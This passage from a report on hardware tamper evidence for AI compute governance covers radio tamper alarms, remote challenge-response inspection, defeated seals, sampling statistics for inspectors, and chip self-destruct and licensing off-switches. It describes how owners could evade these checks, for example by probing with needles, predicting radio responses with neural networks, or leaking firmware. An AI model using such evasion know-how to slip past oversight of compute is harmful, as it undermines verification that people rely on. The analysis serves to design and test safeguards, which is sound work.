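where a is the present signal strength and b is the strength in the reference. The result is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. If a signal becomes 10 percent stronger, d is about 0.0045, even at a frequency where the signal is a thousand times weaker than elsewhere. A plain subtraction would almost ignore the weak frequencies. The device averages d over all frequencies, raises an alarm if the average is too high, and deletes its secrets.

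To test this, the researchers had a robot lower metal needles, 0.1 to 2 millimetres thick, through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio detected even the thinnest needle once it was 16 millimetres deep. A 0.3-millimetre needle had no noticeable effect for about the first 10 millimetres, because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall.

This blind zone can extend a quarter of a wavelength from the wall, which is roughly 1 to 4 centimetres at the frequencies Staat and colleagues used. A server's main circuit board lies near the bottom of the case, so they expected its underside to be open to attack unless the server was redesigned.

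Their more realistic test used a running PowerEdge 2850 server. The robot could reach the inside through 170 holes, but the main tests used 117 holes in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. For ten days the robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres, while the processors alternated between idling and full load, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C.

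The fingerprint changed with the server's load even when the needle was outside. To reduce this effect, the researchers measured the intact server 300 times under varying loads and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. They set the alarm threshold so that the intact server never triggered it.

| Equipment | Time per measurement | Needle positions detected, out of 117 |
|---|---|---|
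| Laboratory network analyser | 0.25 seconds | 114 to 116 |
| Radio chips costing less than $5 each | 0.7 seconds | 90 to 108 |

The laboratory instrument performed very well but would be impractical to install in every server. The cheap chips missed between 8 and 23 percent of the positions. Some positions were consistently harder to detect, so an owner with many identical servers might learn where those positions are. The figures exclude the 53 reachable holes that were not part of the main tests.

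The absence of false alarms does not yet mean much. The researchers chose the threshold to produce that result, and ten days with one server are far too little to predict the losses among 100,000 servers.

Measurement speed is another limit, because an intruder could have a few seconds before the alarm. The researchers averaged ten measurements at a time, which takes 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap chips, though they had not tried to make either fast.

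### Fans, plastic and forged signals

Fans make tampering harder to detect by radio because their metal parts keep moving. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer case. With a fan running, the system either gave false alarms 83 percent of the time or, with a more tolerant threshold, missed 77 percent of the insertions.

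They then added a reconfigurable surface, a panel whose small elements can each be switched to reflect radio waves differently. By choosing settings at which the needle had a large effect and the fan a small one, they reduced missed insertions to about 23 percent without false alarms. This is a large improvement, but how stable the system would be over months is an open question. Air-cooled AI servers have many powerful fans, so they would be harder to monitor than a desktop computer with one.

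The surface also addresses a weakness in the original design, which always expects the same radio pattern, so an intruder might hide a change by feeding the receiver a suitable false signal. If the surface keeps switching between settings, the expected pattern keeps changing, and the false signal would have to change with it. The surface also lets the system use a narrower frequency band, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations.

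All the probes in the original experiments were metal. Materials that let radio waves through would disturb the pattern less, and Staat and colleagues left them for later work. Petrie and Aarne mention radio measurement as an option for AI accelerators but point out the same gap. However, inserting a needle is a subtle intrusion. Removing the lid had a far greater effect, so an owner who opened the case to replace parts would be much easier to detect than one who only tapped a wire.

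The company PHYSEC already uses the technology to protect components of critical infrastructure, according to CASA, a research cluster in Bochum. PHYSEC's founder, Christian Zenger, is a co-author of *Anti-Tamper Radio*.

### When the needle comes out again

Anti-Tamper Radio also gives only a live alarm. In the experiments, the server's lid had 636 holes, each 2.5 millimetres wide, which hardly affected the radio waves because the waves are several centimetres long. When the robot pulled out the needle after each test, the radio pattern returned to roughly what it had been. An inspector who measured the case the next day would find nothing unusual, whereas a capacitive cover with even one such hole would have broken tracks.

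The radio must therefore run continuously on mains or battery power, and the device must erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have tampered with the monitoring system during the outage. The device therefore needs batteries, which capacitive covers were meant to eliminate.

Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte had proposed a way around this in *Enclosure-PUF*: deriving a key from the radio pattern, much as a capacitive cover derives one from its mesh, without an alarm or deletion circuit. They demonstrated this with a cheap homemade setup using aluminium foil. Staat and colleagues agree that the method could work as a PUF in principle, but it would first require establishing how much randomness the pattern contains, which they call non-trivial.

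Even a working radio key would reveal only changes still present when the device starts up. An added chip or a moved cable might change the key, but a needle inserted and withdrawn while the power was off probably would not. A radio key therefore could not fully replace a cover that stays damaged after an intrusion.

A technician can take a new reference measurement after a repair. This makes maintenance easier but is also a risk, so the verifier would have to control this step, as with re-enrolling a capacitive cover. Ageing creates a similar problem. The system could follow slow drift by gradually updating its reference, but Staat and colleagues warn that this might open new ways to attack it.

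### Fresh challenges for a sealed room

In a server, the monitoring electronics have to be trustworthy. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) shows how a verifier can use radio measurements even when the owner controls all the equipment on site. The method was intended for stored nuclear warheads, where the main goal is to ensure that inactive warheads stay inactive, according to the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer*.

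The test room was a steel container 6 metres long. It held two antennas, 20 small aluminium mirrors that reflected radio waves, and empty steel drums in place of warheads. A motor could turn each mirror to any of 200 positions. Each combination of mirror positions was a challenge, and the radio pattern it produced was the response.

The verifier visits once to install the equipment, seal the room and record the responses to a long list of random challenges, which is kept secret. After that, the verifier sends challenges remotely, and the owner has to set the mirrors, take a measurement and return the result within a short time. If the result matches the recorded response, the verifier accepts it and never uses that challenge again, so replaying an old response does not work.

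The interval between challenges has to be short, perhaps a minute, or the owner could enter the room and put everything back before the next one. To make the secret list last longer, the verifier mixes in random challenges whose responses nobody has recorded. The owner cannot tell which ones the verifier can check. If the verifier sends one challenge a minute and can check one in ten, an owner who disturbs the room for an hour has only about a 0.2 percent chance of avoiding all the checkable ones. A year's supply would be about 53,000 recorded responses, which the verifier could collect in about six hours, since each takes 0.4 seconds.

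Moving one drum by about 1 millimetre detectably changed the measurements, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. Responses to the same challenge stayed similar for four weeks.

An owner could not feasibly record every possible response in advance. The 20 mirrors have about 10^46 settings, but many produce almost the same pattern. Tobisch and colleagues found that a mirror has to turn 44 degrees before the difference is reliably detectable, so each has about 8 useful positions. This leaves 8^20, or about 10^18, different challenges. At 0.4 seconds each, recording the responses to all of them would take about 15 billion years.

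Predicting the responses is more realistic. The researchers trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million challenges and their responses. With a million examples, the best network could not imitate a room with 16 to 20 mirrors well enough to fool the verifier, but its errors shrank steadily as the data grew. By extrapolation, it would need about 3 million examples to succeed with 16 mirrors, which would take about two weeks to collect, and about 11 million with 20 mirrors, which would take about eight weeks.

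Eight weeks is short if the inspector comes only once a year. The estimate favours the attacker, because fooling the verifier consistently would take more accurate predictions than the researchers assumed, but an AI company would be unusually good at making such predictions. The verifier could use more mirrors. If the required data keeps growing with the number of mirrors as it did between 16 and 20, roughly 28 would be enough for a year, although better learning methods could shorten that. The verifier could also use slower motors, since the owner can collect examples only as fast as the mirrors turn.

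Tobisch and colleagues name data centres among the possible uses. A working data centre would be difficult to monitor this way because fans turn and technicians open doors and replace parts. The method looks better suited to a sealed store of accelerators that must stay unused under an agreement, since it would be as still as the container of drums.

The lasting record is the verifier's own log of wrong, late and missing responses, which the owner cannot alter. The room itself keeps no record, so if the owner takes a drum out and returns it to within a fraction of a millimetre, the correct responses should resume. A power cut also causes missing responses, and the owner could remove something during the cut and put it back before the power returns. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how long responses may be missing before the verifier can demand to see the room.

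## When a tamper record can be undone and what an inspector can conclude from it

A record of tampering is useful only if the owner cannot restore or replace it before the inspector arrives. Seals on cargo, medicines and nuclear material show how hard this is. A seal only has to look different after someone has opened it, and it does little to keep anyone out. The metal seal of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, is a coin-sized copper and brass device whose cap snaps shut to close a wire loop, according to NEI Magazine.

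### Seals that people could undo

For years a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to defeat such seals, which means opening them and then restoring or replacing them without an inspector noticing. In one early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, the team defeated all 79 designs it examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports the same result for 198 more, including electronic seals. Petrie and Aarne cite this work when they mention Cold War seals "that can apparently be broken", although many of the designs were still in critical use when the team tested them.

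By 2006 the team had examined 244 seal designs. Half had high-security uses, and 46 protected nuclear material. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that a practised person took 1.4 minutes on average to defeat a seal. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added about 0.3 seconds to that time. Expensive electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors believed the electronic reader even when they could see damage.

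People are also poor at spotting tampering by eye. At a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had opened, and did no better than guessing. In another test, volunteers who looked for forgeries among clay seals of the kind used in ancient Mesopotamia were wrong nearly a third of the time and called too many impressions fake. The forgeries were 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller than the originals, so a careful comparison with a genuine impression would have exposed them.

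These results apply to seals as people normally use them. About 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly better ways of installing and checking the seals. But the Los Alamos team used basic tools, and the owner of a data centre could afford much better ones.

### Recording that nothing has happened yet

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) argue in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* that ordinary seals have a basic design flaw because they must keep the evidence of an intrusion until someone inspects them, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or fit a new seal. They propose storing a secret, which they call "anti-evidence", at installation and erasing it at the first sign of intrusion. While the secret remains, it shows that nobody has opened the container yet. The IBM cards apply the same principle when they erase the key they need for attestation.

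One of the team's prototypes, the Time Trap, contains about $8 worth of parts and sits inside the container. When started, it generates a random key and uses it to compute a new two-letter code every minute. If light enters the container, the device erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. An intruder can close the container again but cannot work out the code for the minute when the inspector will open it. With 13 possible letters in each position, a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. A four-byte secret would reduce this to 1 in 4.3 billion.

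The seal is reusable, so an intruder could restart it, but it would then generate a new key and its codes would no longer match the inspector's records. An owner who resets the seal therefore hides nothing, as long as the inspector keeps the original record and accepts no other.

### Six premises

Suppose an owner opens a device in March, uses it outside the rules and restores it before an inspection in December. The inspector can still count on finding out if all of these premises hold:

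1. Every intrusion that is useful to the owner changes the barrier or erases a secret.
2. Nobody can repair or copy the barrier closely enough to pass inspection.
3. The erased secret existed nowhere else.
4. The owner cannot enrol the altered device as if it were intact.
5. The verifier gets a fresh answer from the device and not a recording.
6. The record lasts while the power is off.

A particle tag contains no secret, so the third premise does not apply to it. The second premise matters less for a battery-powered mesh, because repairing the mesh does not restore the key.

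Some useful intrusions do not change the record. A hole 0.1 millimetres wide can miss the tracks of the capacitive cover, and the Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an IBM card through software, without touching its envelope. A verifier can partly address this by specifying the smallest hole that an enclosure must detect and asking independent laboratories to test it. The enclosure does not have to detect every scratch, because an owner who wants to bypass the monitoring hardware must reach particular wires with a tool. However, laboratories can test only the methods they think of, and a record cannot catch attacks that leave no trace or changes made before enrolment. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers supply-chain sabotage the more serious threat from states, because one hidden flaw can spread through a whole production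 run.

**Can the owner remake the barrier?** Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar point out in *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder* that a copy of an "unclonable" object only has to give the response the measuring instrument expects. The copy could have a different size and structure, or even be an electronic device that generates that response. They suggest ranking designs by structural sensitivity, which is how much the fingerprint changes when someone alters the object slightly.

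An owner who repairs one drilled hole has an easier task than a forger, because most of the barrier is still original. After the researchers repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole in the capacitive cover, 120 of its 128 readings had not changed. A verifier should therefore consider both how well experts can repair a barrier and how hard it is to copy. A second kind of instrument helps, because a mended track may have the right capacitance but look wrong under a microscope.

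**Does the secret exist anywhere else?** Banks kept copies of their early modules' keys, whereas IBM's cards generate their own. If many devices share a secret, such as their firmware, a leak from one exposes it for all of them. A damaged coating or cover still holds part of its secret. In the Philips experiment, that part left few enough possible keys for a data-centre owner to try them all. Longer fingerprints and wiretap codes should prevent this, but the evidence so far comes from calculations and simulations.

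**Can the owner enrol a new fingerprint?** A verifier can make re-enrolment harmless by controlling which fingerprints are accepted. Rührmair and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The verifier can keep the original fingerprints in a central database, or a trusted authority can sign each fingerprint together with information about the item and attach the signature to the item. An inspector can check the signature offline, and neither the item nor the reader needs to contain a secret.

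Whoever holds the signing key can still approve a false fingerprint. If a state owns the enclosure and controls the company that signs its fingerprint, the signature proves little. Two rival states could instead require signatures from both sides. They would also have to watch repairs closely, because a technician who legitimately opens an enclosure and re-enrols it could hide earlier tampering.

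During the Cold War, a researcher named Bauder proposed spraying a particle tag onto nuclear missiles. Inspectors would light the tag from several angles and compare it with earlier pictures. The scheme's supporters assumed that even an owner who knew the angles and patterns could not make a second layer that matched. But the owner could have sent copies of the old pictures to inspectors who requested new ones remotely, so the scheme required inspectors to visit the missiles with their own trusted equipment.

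Attestation avoids this problem because each signature covers a fresh random number. However, a tamper record cannot reveal that an owner has swapped in a spare chip to do forbidden work elsewhere.

A device may need power to detect an intrusion even if it needs none to preserve the record. A battery-powered mesh cannot detect an intrusion without its battery, but losing the battery also erases the key, so the owner cannot use the time without power to tamper unnoticed. The key then stays erased without power. Damage to a drilled cover also remains, but a live radio alarm leaves no lasting record by itself.

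### How four designs compare

The table applies these premises to the main designs, assuming that the verifier keeps its own list of accepted keys or fingerprints.

| Premise | Battery-powered mesh | Chip coating | Capacitive cover | Conventional seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intrusions cause a change | No known physical way around it | On the coated side only | For holes of at least 0.3 mm; seam untested | Often not |
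| Nobody can repair it well enough | Matters little once the key is gone | Untested | Doubtful against experts | False for all 244 designs studied |
| No other copy of the secret | Yes, if the card makes its own key | Most of the fingerprint survives damage | Much of the fingerprint survives damage | No secret |
| No false enrolment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the verifier can recognise a replacement |
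| Fresh answer | Yes, by signature | Yes, by signature | Yes, by signature | Only if the inspector examines it in person |
| Lasts without power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone repairs or replaces it |

The battery-powered mesh does best, but it is also the most prone to false alarms. The coating and the cover need no battery but depend on the damage being hard to repair, and nobody has tested this against an owner with thousands of samples to practise on. A conventional seal fails on the most important criterion, but it may still be worth adding to another barrier because the owner would then have to restore both.

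### How many chips to inspect

Earlier, the chance that a random sample contains an opened chip was 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the fraction of chips opened and n is the number inspected. That formula assumes the inspector recognises every mark. If the inspector recognises a mark only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − fd)^n

With 1 percent of 100,000 chips opened, the results are:

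| Condition of the marks | d | Sample of 300 | Sample of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and always recognised | 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| Missed half the time | 0.5 | 78% | 95% |
| Undone before the inspection | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Inspecting more chips makes up for marks that are hard to see, but doesn't help if the owner can remove them all. Because permanent marks remain, an owner who escapes discovery one year faces the same risk at the next year's inspection. The last column therefore also gives the chance of discovery over two annual inspections of 300 chips each.

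The 78 percent figure is correct only if each miss is a separate accident, such as an inspector overlooking a scratch. A skilled owner is more likely to have one repair method that either gets past the inspector's instrument every time or never does. If the two are equally likely, the chance of discovery with 300 chips is half of 95 percent, or about 48 percent, and even inspecting all 100,000 chips could not raise it above 50 percent. A second, different test would help more than a larger sample. The verifier should also measure d by asking its own technicians to open and repair some devices and mixing these with intact ones. Johnston and colleagues consider practice with many attacked samples essential for inspectors, but find that few organisations are willing to pay for it.

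Small violations are hard to catch by sampling. If the owner opens only 100 of the 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including an opened chip, and a 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 3,000. This matters more for secrets than for large training runs, since a single opened device may be enough to steal a model or learn how to open the others.

The inspector must also draw the sample from a register of every chip delivered, including failed ones. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could report a small number of opened devices as "lost". If the inspector samples only the chips on the racks, an owner can hide opened ones by listing them as scrap. The verifier could require the remains of every scrapped chip and count any chip whose remains are missing as opened.

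### What a broken record proves

If a device has lost its key or its fingerprint no longer matches, the verifier cannot trust anything the device has reported since its last good reading. But neither fault proves that the owner opened the device. Johnston and colleagues note that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering, so the 100 false alarms a year assumed earlier for a fleet of 100,000 would all look suspicious.

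An inspector who treats every broken record as proof of cheating will often accuse honest owners. Suppose the owner has left a year's false alarms in place, so 0.1 percent of the chips have broken records for innocent reasons. Suppose also that a cheating owner has opened 1 percent of the chips and cannot hide any marks. The next table shows the results of different rules for a sample of 300 chips.

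| Broken records needed for an accusation | Honest owner accused | Cheating owner accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 2 or more | 4% | 84% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 64% |

A larger sample separates the two cases better. With 1,000 chips and a limit of five broken records, the inspector would accuse about 98 percent of such cheats but only 0.4 percent of honest owners.

These figures also assume that false alarms are independent, but in practice they often come in groups. A failed cooling system or a cold delivery lorry could set off hundreds in one afternoon. The parties therefore need rules for handling each alarm as well as a limit on the number of alarms.

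The most useful rule would require the owner to report a broken record within a day or so and hand over the device unopened. Honest owners would then have few unexplained cases when the inspector arrived, and an unreported one would be much more suspicious. A dishonest owner would gain little from calling an opened chip a false alarm, because they would have to hand it over. Without this rule, an owner could hide some opened chips among the false alarms. If an honest fleet produces 100 false alarms a year on average, chance will often change the number by 10 or 20, so 20 extra cases would not stand out.

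The verifier would then examine the device. A hole in the mesh is strong evidence of deliberate intrusion. An erased key inside an intact mesh is ambiguous, but the verifier can check whether its own sensors recorded a power cut or extreme temperatures at the time. If the cause remains unclear, the verifier can withdraw the device without accusing anyone. Honest owners would then lose devices to false alarms, so the agreement would have to say who bears the loss.

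### On site, by attestation or by regular signal

An inspector on site can examine the barrier with a trusted instrument instead of relying on the device's electronics. This is the only way to read a particle tag or a conventional seal reliably, and the best way to find a hole that the device failed to detect. But it is slow. If each device takes ten minutes, 300 devices take 50 hours, so inspectors will not examine all 100,000.

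The inspector may also be careless or bribed. Johnston and colleagues therefore do not tell the inspector the correct code in advance. The inspector has to read it from the seal and report it to headquarters, which can then tell whether the inspection took place. A verifier could use the same method for governed chips by sending each inspector a fresh random number for the devices to sign.

Remote attestation can cover every device rather than a sample. If an intrusion always erases the key, a valid answer in December shows that nobody opened the device in March. But someone who extracted a key could forge valid answers, so attestation works best together with visits. The verifier can ask all 100,000 devices for a signature and then examine 300 that answered correctly. A hole in any of these would show that the owner had opened a device and kept its key, which is much more serious than an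 ordinary missing answer.

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but rates attestation that can withstand a hostile state as still needing research. The first rating probably applies more to visiting data centres than to recognising expert repairs. Ansari also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and others, whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples. Brundage and others call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

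The third option, which Petrie and Aarne suggest, is for each accelerator to send frequent "all OK" messages and for someone to investigate any accelerator that misses one. This is anti-evidence sent over a network, since the sign of possible tampering is a missing message and an intruder has no alarm to suppress. The messages must be impossible to prepare in advance, for example because each one answers a new random number from the verifier.

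How often a device should send a signal depends on whether it keeps a lasting record of intrusion. If an intrusion permanently erases the key, a weekly signal will reveal it as surely as one sent every minute, and more frequent signals only date the intrusion more precisely. If the device has only a live alarm, the interval between signals has to be shorter than the time an intruder needs to get in and out.

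Devices that nobody has tampered with will often fail to send a signal. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 accelerators suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If every interruption stopped one accelerator from sending its signal, a fleet of 100,000 would miss about 54 signals a day. Most of these devices would presumably send valid signals again after a restart, whereas a device whose key had been erased could not. The verifier could therefore ignore short gaps and investigate only devices that do not recover.

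Cameras could help explain the remaining cases by showing whether anyone approached the rack. Most data centres already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think international inspectors would probably install their own.

### When evidence is enough

The main proposals agree that tamper evidence can be enough without an automatic response, but under different conditions. Petrie and Aarne accept it for claims about past use and want most owners to lose more than they gain by cheating. They expect a company to trust only a few employees with knowledge of the cheating, because any of them could become a whistleblower, while a state might use hundreds of specialists. They estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years. It would probably be simpler to build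 than a responsive one because it needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical hurdle. They rate self-destructing chips only "medium", and estimate that either would take one to five years. Both ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. They stress that tamper evidence only helps detect violators, so it has to come with enforcement. They also expect inspectors to find it easy to check chips for tampering if the chips have good tamper evidence "to begin with".

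Ansari recommends a different standard for each kind of owner. Against companies and other private groups, protection has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, which have laboratories that can edit individual chips, an attack has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari takes the IAEA as a model and argues that even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time. This argument is stronger for a barrier on the chip itself than for an enclosure around a whole server tray, because opening the enclosure is less delicate work and gives access to several chips at once.

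Delay is a problem for all three proposals. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days. That many chips would be about 2 percent of a fleet of 100,000. If an owner opened them for a forbidden training run of the same size, an annual sample of 300 would have a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the inspection might come ten months after the run ended, and by then the owner could have copied the model anywhere. A daily signal would reveal the missing chips before the run had properly started, if opening them erased their keys.

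Early discovery helps only if someone acts on it. The online essay *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* describes keeping the accelerators in something like a military base, where even a successful thief might need months to put them to use. Noticing a breach would then be much easier than preventing one, and the enclosure would not have to be perfect. But the plan assumes that "something serious happens" after a breach, and the essay leaves open whether the parties would agree to that.

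## Erasing a secret compared with disabling the chip

A device can automatically impose a penalty for being opened. IBM's cards do this by erasing their keys. That is enough to protect a bank, because a thief who steals its security module wants the keys and has only a small computer once they are erased.

After an intrusion erases an AI accelerator's attestation key, the owner can still train models on the chip, because the arithmetic that makes it valuable doesn't require a secret.

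Suppose an owner wants to use 2,048 accelerators, the number DeepSeek used to train V3, for a forbidden training run. If opening a device only erases its keys, the owner can open 2,048 devices and use them all. If opening a device destroys the chip unless technicians stop the mechanism in time, the owner would need to open about 4,100 devices at a 50 percent success rate, or about 20,500 at 10 percent. Disabling the chip makes cheating more expensive, but prevents it only if the technicians almost never succeed.

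Losing a key can also reduce the owner's computing power if other devices require that key. In one design by Petrie and Aarne, accelerators encrypt the data they exchange. Each device has a guarantee processor, an auditable chip that checks the rules and shares its encryption keys only with approved devices. An accelerator that has lost its identity key could not join a cluster of these devices. But an owner who has opened thousands of devices could try to bypass the guarantee processors and connect the accelerators directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that hardware added after manufacture may be easier to separate from the accelerator than built-in hardware.

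### Firmware that only an intact enclosure can decrypt

Petrie and Aarne also consider making the accelerator itself depend on the key. An accelerator needs firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it, and may need coefficients tuned to its hardware. The manufacturer could store this data only in encrypted form, under a key that the device derives from its enclosure, as the device under the capacitive cover does with its own firmware. Drilling through the enclosure would then prevent the accelerator from starting, and this protection would need no battery or destructive mechanism.

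Petrie and Aarne doubt that it would stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device. A rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware. The owner might not need an accomplice, because a running device has to hold the firmware in decrypted form. An owner with thousands of devices could ruin many of them to get one copy.

One possible reply is to make the data unique to each chip, so that a copy from one would not start another. But if the data is physical calibration settings, the owner may be able to measure them again. Petrie and Aarne mention that a working tuning procedure would work as well for an adversary as for the firmware. The owner might also accept rough settings and run the chips more slowly.

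Random data would leave nothing to measure, but the manufacturer would have to delete its own copies. At 10 kilobytes per chip, a list for 100,000 chips would take up one gigabyte, which an employee could carry out on a memory stick. However, deleting the list would prevent the manufacturer from restoring a chip after a false alarm.

A stronger reply is to build the accelerator to reject any firmware not encrypted and authenticated under its own key, so that a leaked copy would be useless without that key. Secure Boot, the usual check that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, would not block a leaked copy, because leaked firmware has a genuine signature. But the new check would be a circuit in the accelerator, and would have to withstand an owner who has already broken into the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can make chips without suitable protection accept unauthorised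 firmware. Encrypted firmware would therefore probably deter a company that cannot get a copy, but the accelerator's own circuits would have to stop a state.

Erasing the data on some chips can disable them. Microchip's *Zeroization* describes two ways to erase the company's PolarFire FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. "Like New" destroys the customer's data and keys, after which the customer can program the chip again. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory's data and keys, and the chip can then do nothing except provide a certificate of the erasure. If the power fails during either process, the chip resumes erasing when it next starts.

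The certificate contains the chip's serial number and a number chosen by the user, so it could help an owner prove that a retired chip is unusable. A governed chip would have to exclude the "Like New" option, or the owner could wipe the chip and reuse it. The method is less useful for an accelerator, whose multiplication circuits are permanent and do not depend on a stored configuration.

### Destroying the circuit

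Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable an accelerator permanently.

| Method | Can it be added to an existing design? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Excess voltage from stored charge | Yes, without changing the main chip | A proposal that uses fairly simple circuitry |
| Antifuses | No | An established type of memory, proposed for a new purpose |
| Reactive material | Uncertain | Experimental |

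In the first method, capacitors charge while the device runs and release a damaging voltage if it detects an intrusion. The damage must reach a part the owner cannot replace. If it ruins only a power component beside the accelerator, a technician can fit a new one.

An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. Manufacturers already use antifuses to store data that must never change. An accelerator could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they form a particular pattern. Closing many at once would permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne call this method highly effective, but designers would have to include it from the start.

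The third method would ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface to destroy critical parts with heat. It resembles the thermite charges in military devices, but a data centre would have to install thousands of such charges among expensive equipment.

All three need energy at the moment of intrusion. Capacitors lose their charge, so a device that has been in storage for months may be unable to destroy itself. Petrie and Aarne would keep the sensors running on a battery, which brings back the shipping and maintenance problems of the IBM cards. Encrypted firmware avoids this problem because a damaged fingerprint stays damaged while the power is off.

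Researchers have come closest to on-chip destruction by destroying keys. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, Hunt-Schroeder's 2025 dissertation at the University of Vermont, demonstrates a PUF that physically destroys the source of its own key, and describes it as the first such design proven in silicon. The measurements come from test chips made with processes as advanced as 3 nanometres. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reports that such a chip could destroy itself if someone tampered with the metal case around it.

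Intrusion detection inside the chip is also commercially available. Microchip's *Security Mesh* describes a mesh that covers the sensitive parts of a chip and sends an alarm when a track breaks. The customer chooses the response, such as erasing keys. But destroying a small key source is much easier than reliably ruining an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. A destructive mechanism for an accelerator would also have to withstand years of heat without triggering accidentally.

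### Thousands of locks inside the accelerator

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that needs no intact enclosure, because it stops working unless someone keeps authorising it. Designers would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or directing data. A block works as follows:

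1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and prevents its operation from running.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, increases the allowance.
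5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the operation until a new licence arrives.

Disconnecting a chip from the network would block a remote "off" command, but with this scheme it also cuts off new licences. The owner cannot reuse old licences, because each is valid for only one random number. With 10,000 blocks in each of a million chips and two licences per block a day, the authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new random number matches any earlier one would then be about 10⁻²⁵.

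Petrie's main design contains no secret for an intruder to steal, because its key is public. To use the chip without licences, an intruder would have to alter most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If this took 5,000 alterations and each succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent of the chips would survive.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would then contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the 40,000-transistor limit tight once designers add protection against leaks and induced errors. Leaks matter less in the main design, which holds no secret, but protection against errors would take space. Blocks four times as large would still use only about 2 percent of the H100's transistors.

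Having many blocks does not protect against a flaw they all share. If an attacker stole the authoriser's private key, every chip with the matching public key would accept forged licences. The authoriser could not replace the public key, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign licences jointly, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several block designs in each chip.

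One of these designs uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and every licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. If the block allows one guess a second, guessing them would take about a year.

Because the main design stores no secrets on the chip, a verifier cannot tell which chip produced a random number. An owner could therefore submit numbers from hidden chips as if they came from registered ones. The authoriser could limit how many chips were running, but would not know which ones. If each block shared a secret with the authoriser, the authoriser could identify the chips, but they would then contain secrets again.

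The blocks also do not check what the chip computes. For a simpler firmware version, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authoriser should renew licences only after auditors have seen evidence of compliance. If that evidence comes from monitoring hardware, the owner could open the device, bypass the monitor and continue to receive licences. An embedded off-switch can therefore control whether a chip runs even if the chip has no enclosure, but the verifier would still need an enclosure, or some other source of evidence, to know how the owner has used the chip.

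### What engineers have built

Petrie's paper presents a design but reports no prototype or simulation. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Two other projects have tested parts of the idea.

In a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) added an off-switch to the circuit descriptions of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch disables or slows the processor when a trusted monitor sends an encrypted message. Forzani verified that the circuit authenticated messages correctly and rejected repeated ones. It would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area and take about 1,376 clock cycles to check a message. However, the switch is a single module with a stored secret key, so it has the central point of failure that Petrie wants to avoid. It also acts only when a message arrives,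 so an owner who blocks the message can keep computing.

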